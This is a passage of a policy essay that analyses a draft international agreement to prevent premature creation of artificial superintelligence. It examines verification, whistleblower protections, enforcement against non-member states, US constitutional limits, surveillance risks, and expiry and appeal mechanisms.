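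The draft protects people who report violations. Employers could not enforce secrecy agreements against them, and governments would have to offer them and their families asylum. These protections should help expose large projects. Suppose each member of a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. With 200 members, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. With five members, it is only about 5%, and a government would presumably lower it further by choosing its five most loyal scientists.

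Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice, particularly if they worked on a new approach to AI that needed little computation. In his talk, Scher called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

### Evasion by the leading members

The agreement is weakest against its two most powerful members, the United States and China. Inspecting a suspected secret site would require the consent of the Executive Council, which would at first consist of those two countries, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft's inspections are modelled, has a better rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes against it. The draft tries to compensate by having both countries gather their own intelligence and by giving them all the information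 the coalition collects. Either country could then act on a suspicion that the other was cheating, but it would have no neutral way to confirm it.

Even a willing government might have trouble detecting research done by AI. Inspectors can question human researchers and identify their employers, but with AI they would have to work out whether thousands of copies of a model were designing training methods or writing ordinary software. Scher expected this to make verification much harder if an agreement came too late. When he and his colleagues wrote the draft, it was not obvious to them that existing models could advance the creation of superintelligence. METR's estimate that AI has since sped up Anthropic's progress makes that judgment much less reliable. An agreement signed now would probably have to restrict how people use the best existing models as well as how they train new ones, and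 Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such controls would be more invasive.

The delay has also weakened the training limit. If training methods have become three times as efficient since November 2025, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP can now produce a model about as good as DeepSeek-V3, which the original limit would have ruled out.

### States that refuse to join

Scher and colleagues think that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They expect an agreement between only the two countries to last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. Their draft agreement would therefore deny AI chips and the machines for making them to states that don't join. Countries that joined could keep using their chips under supervision, which would be a substantial reward for most of them.

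If trade controls and sanctions failed, members could sabotage or bomb the facilities of a state trying to build superintelligence. Members would agree not to retaliate for a justified attack, but non-members would not be bound by that agreement, and some states that might not join have nuclear weapons. The attackers could also be mistaken. The United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist, and a data centre's purpose is harder to judge than a missile's.

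Scher and colleagues reply that states already use force against dangers of this kind, as Israel and the United States did against Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. They think a clear threat would deter people better than a vague one. Their proposal would limit the purpose of any attack and require the Council to review it. Their argument is strongest if one superintelligence anywhere would threaten everyone. Someone who thinks that outcome very unlikely would have good reason to fear a war over enforcement more.

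Scher, Abecassis and colleagues accept that governments are not yet willing to sign anything like the agreement they propose, and they repeated the point when a version of their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests that the United States and China begin by setting up hotlines, sharing information about large training runs and jointly testing inspection methods. These steps would be useful even if the full agreement never followed.

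### Constitutional limits

American courts could reject part of the research ban. Scher considers the law ambiguous, because neither the hydrogen bomb case nor *Bernstein* left a binding precedent. A treaty would not remove this risk, because the Supreme Court made clear in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that an international agreement cannot override the Constitution.

The limit on training runs would be easier to defend than a ban on teaching or publishing a method, which restricts speech directly. The government's best precedent for such a ban may be *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving training and expert advice to foreign terrorist organisations. But the Court stressed that the law covered only advice coordinated with those groups, and a lecture to American students would be a very different case. Scher and colleagues suggest that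 governments could start by restricting the funding and publication of research. Withdrawing funds is legally safer than restricting publication, but it would have little effect on companies, which do not need the money.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

Tracking thousands of scientists who have broken no law would be a serious intrusion. It would also give governments a list of experts they might want to recruit or silence. Officials from a researcher's own country could attend her interviews to prevent misconduct by foreign inspectors, but their presence would make it harder for her to accuse that country of cheating. In his talk, Scher went further than the draft and suggested adapting the methods governments use to stop intelligence officers from defecting, so that AI researchers could not take critical knowledge to a hostile state.

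Scher and colleagues concede that a government could misuse these powers, but argue that the danger would be greater without an agreement, because superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. To limit misuse, they also propose narrow powers, openness and joint control by several countries. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is near and its makers can control it. But it does little to address the risk to a researcher in an authoritarian state, where the government could use the agreement as an excuse to watch her and no court would stop it.

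The agreement could also protect the companies that are already ahead. They could keep selling models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, while a new company could not lawfully train an equivalent model. This advantage would be limited because anyone may use the large models whose weights are public, and because the leading companies could not improve their own products much further. A government could reduce the advantage by requiring the owners of the largest models to license them at a regulated price. The advantage would be harder to remove between states, because the Executive Council could amend the agreement without the consent of other members.

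### Expiry, appeal and independent review

Scher and colleagues gave the agreement no expiry date, because they do not know how long alignment will take. They suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and broadly agree that their methods will work on superintelligence. The members would hold a review conference every three years, but if the United States and China disagreed about a change, the existing rules would continue.

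An expiry date for the whole agreement would reverse this, since either country could end the restrictions by refusing to renew them. Both could already withdraw with twelve months' notice, but a country that did so would have to give up its large clusters of chips or disable them under supervision. A country that let the agreement expire could keep them. Putting expiry dates on individual research bans and leaving the training limits in place would therefore be safer. If officials could not explain after two years why a topic was still dangerous, scientists could return to it.

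Researchers also need a way to appeal. Under the draft, they could ask the research division to clarify or change a boundary, but the same division would have drawn it, and only governments could use the formal dispute process. The American law on secret patents, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, offers more protection. A peacetime secrecy order lasts a year unless an agency renews it, and the inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce and claim compensation. But agencies renew these orders so routinely that more than 5,000 are in force, and an expiry date does little to protect researchers if officials can extend a ban without persuading anyone outside their own agency.

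A panel independent of both the companies and the research division could hear appeals and decide on renewals. It would need access to secret evidence, because a researcher could hardly argue that her method was harmless without describing it. Its members would need to understand the work but not gain from the decision. The coalition could follow Weinberg's suggestion for scientific panels and appoint people from neighbouring fields, such as statistics, computer security and chip design, and it could add a few judges. The panel could also publish how many projects the division had stopped and how many of those decisions the panel had overturned.
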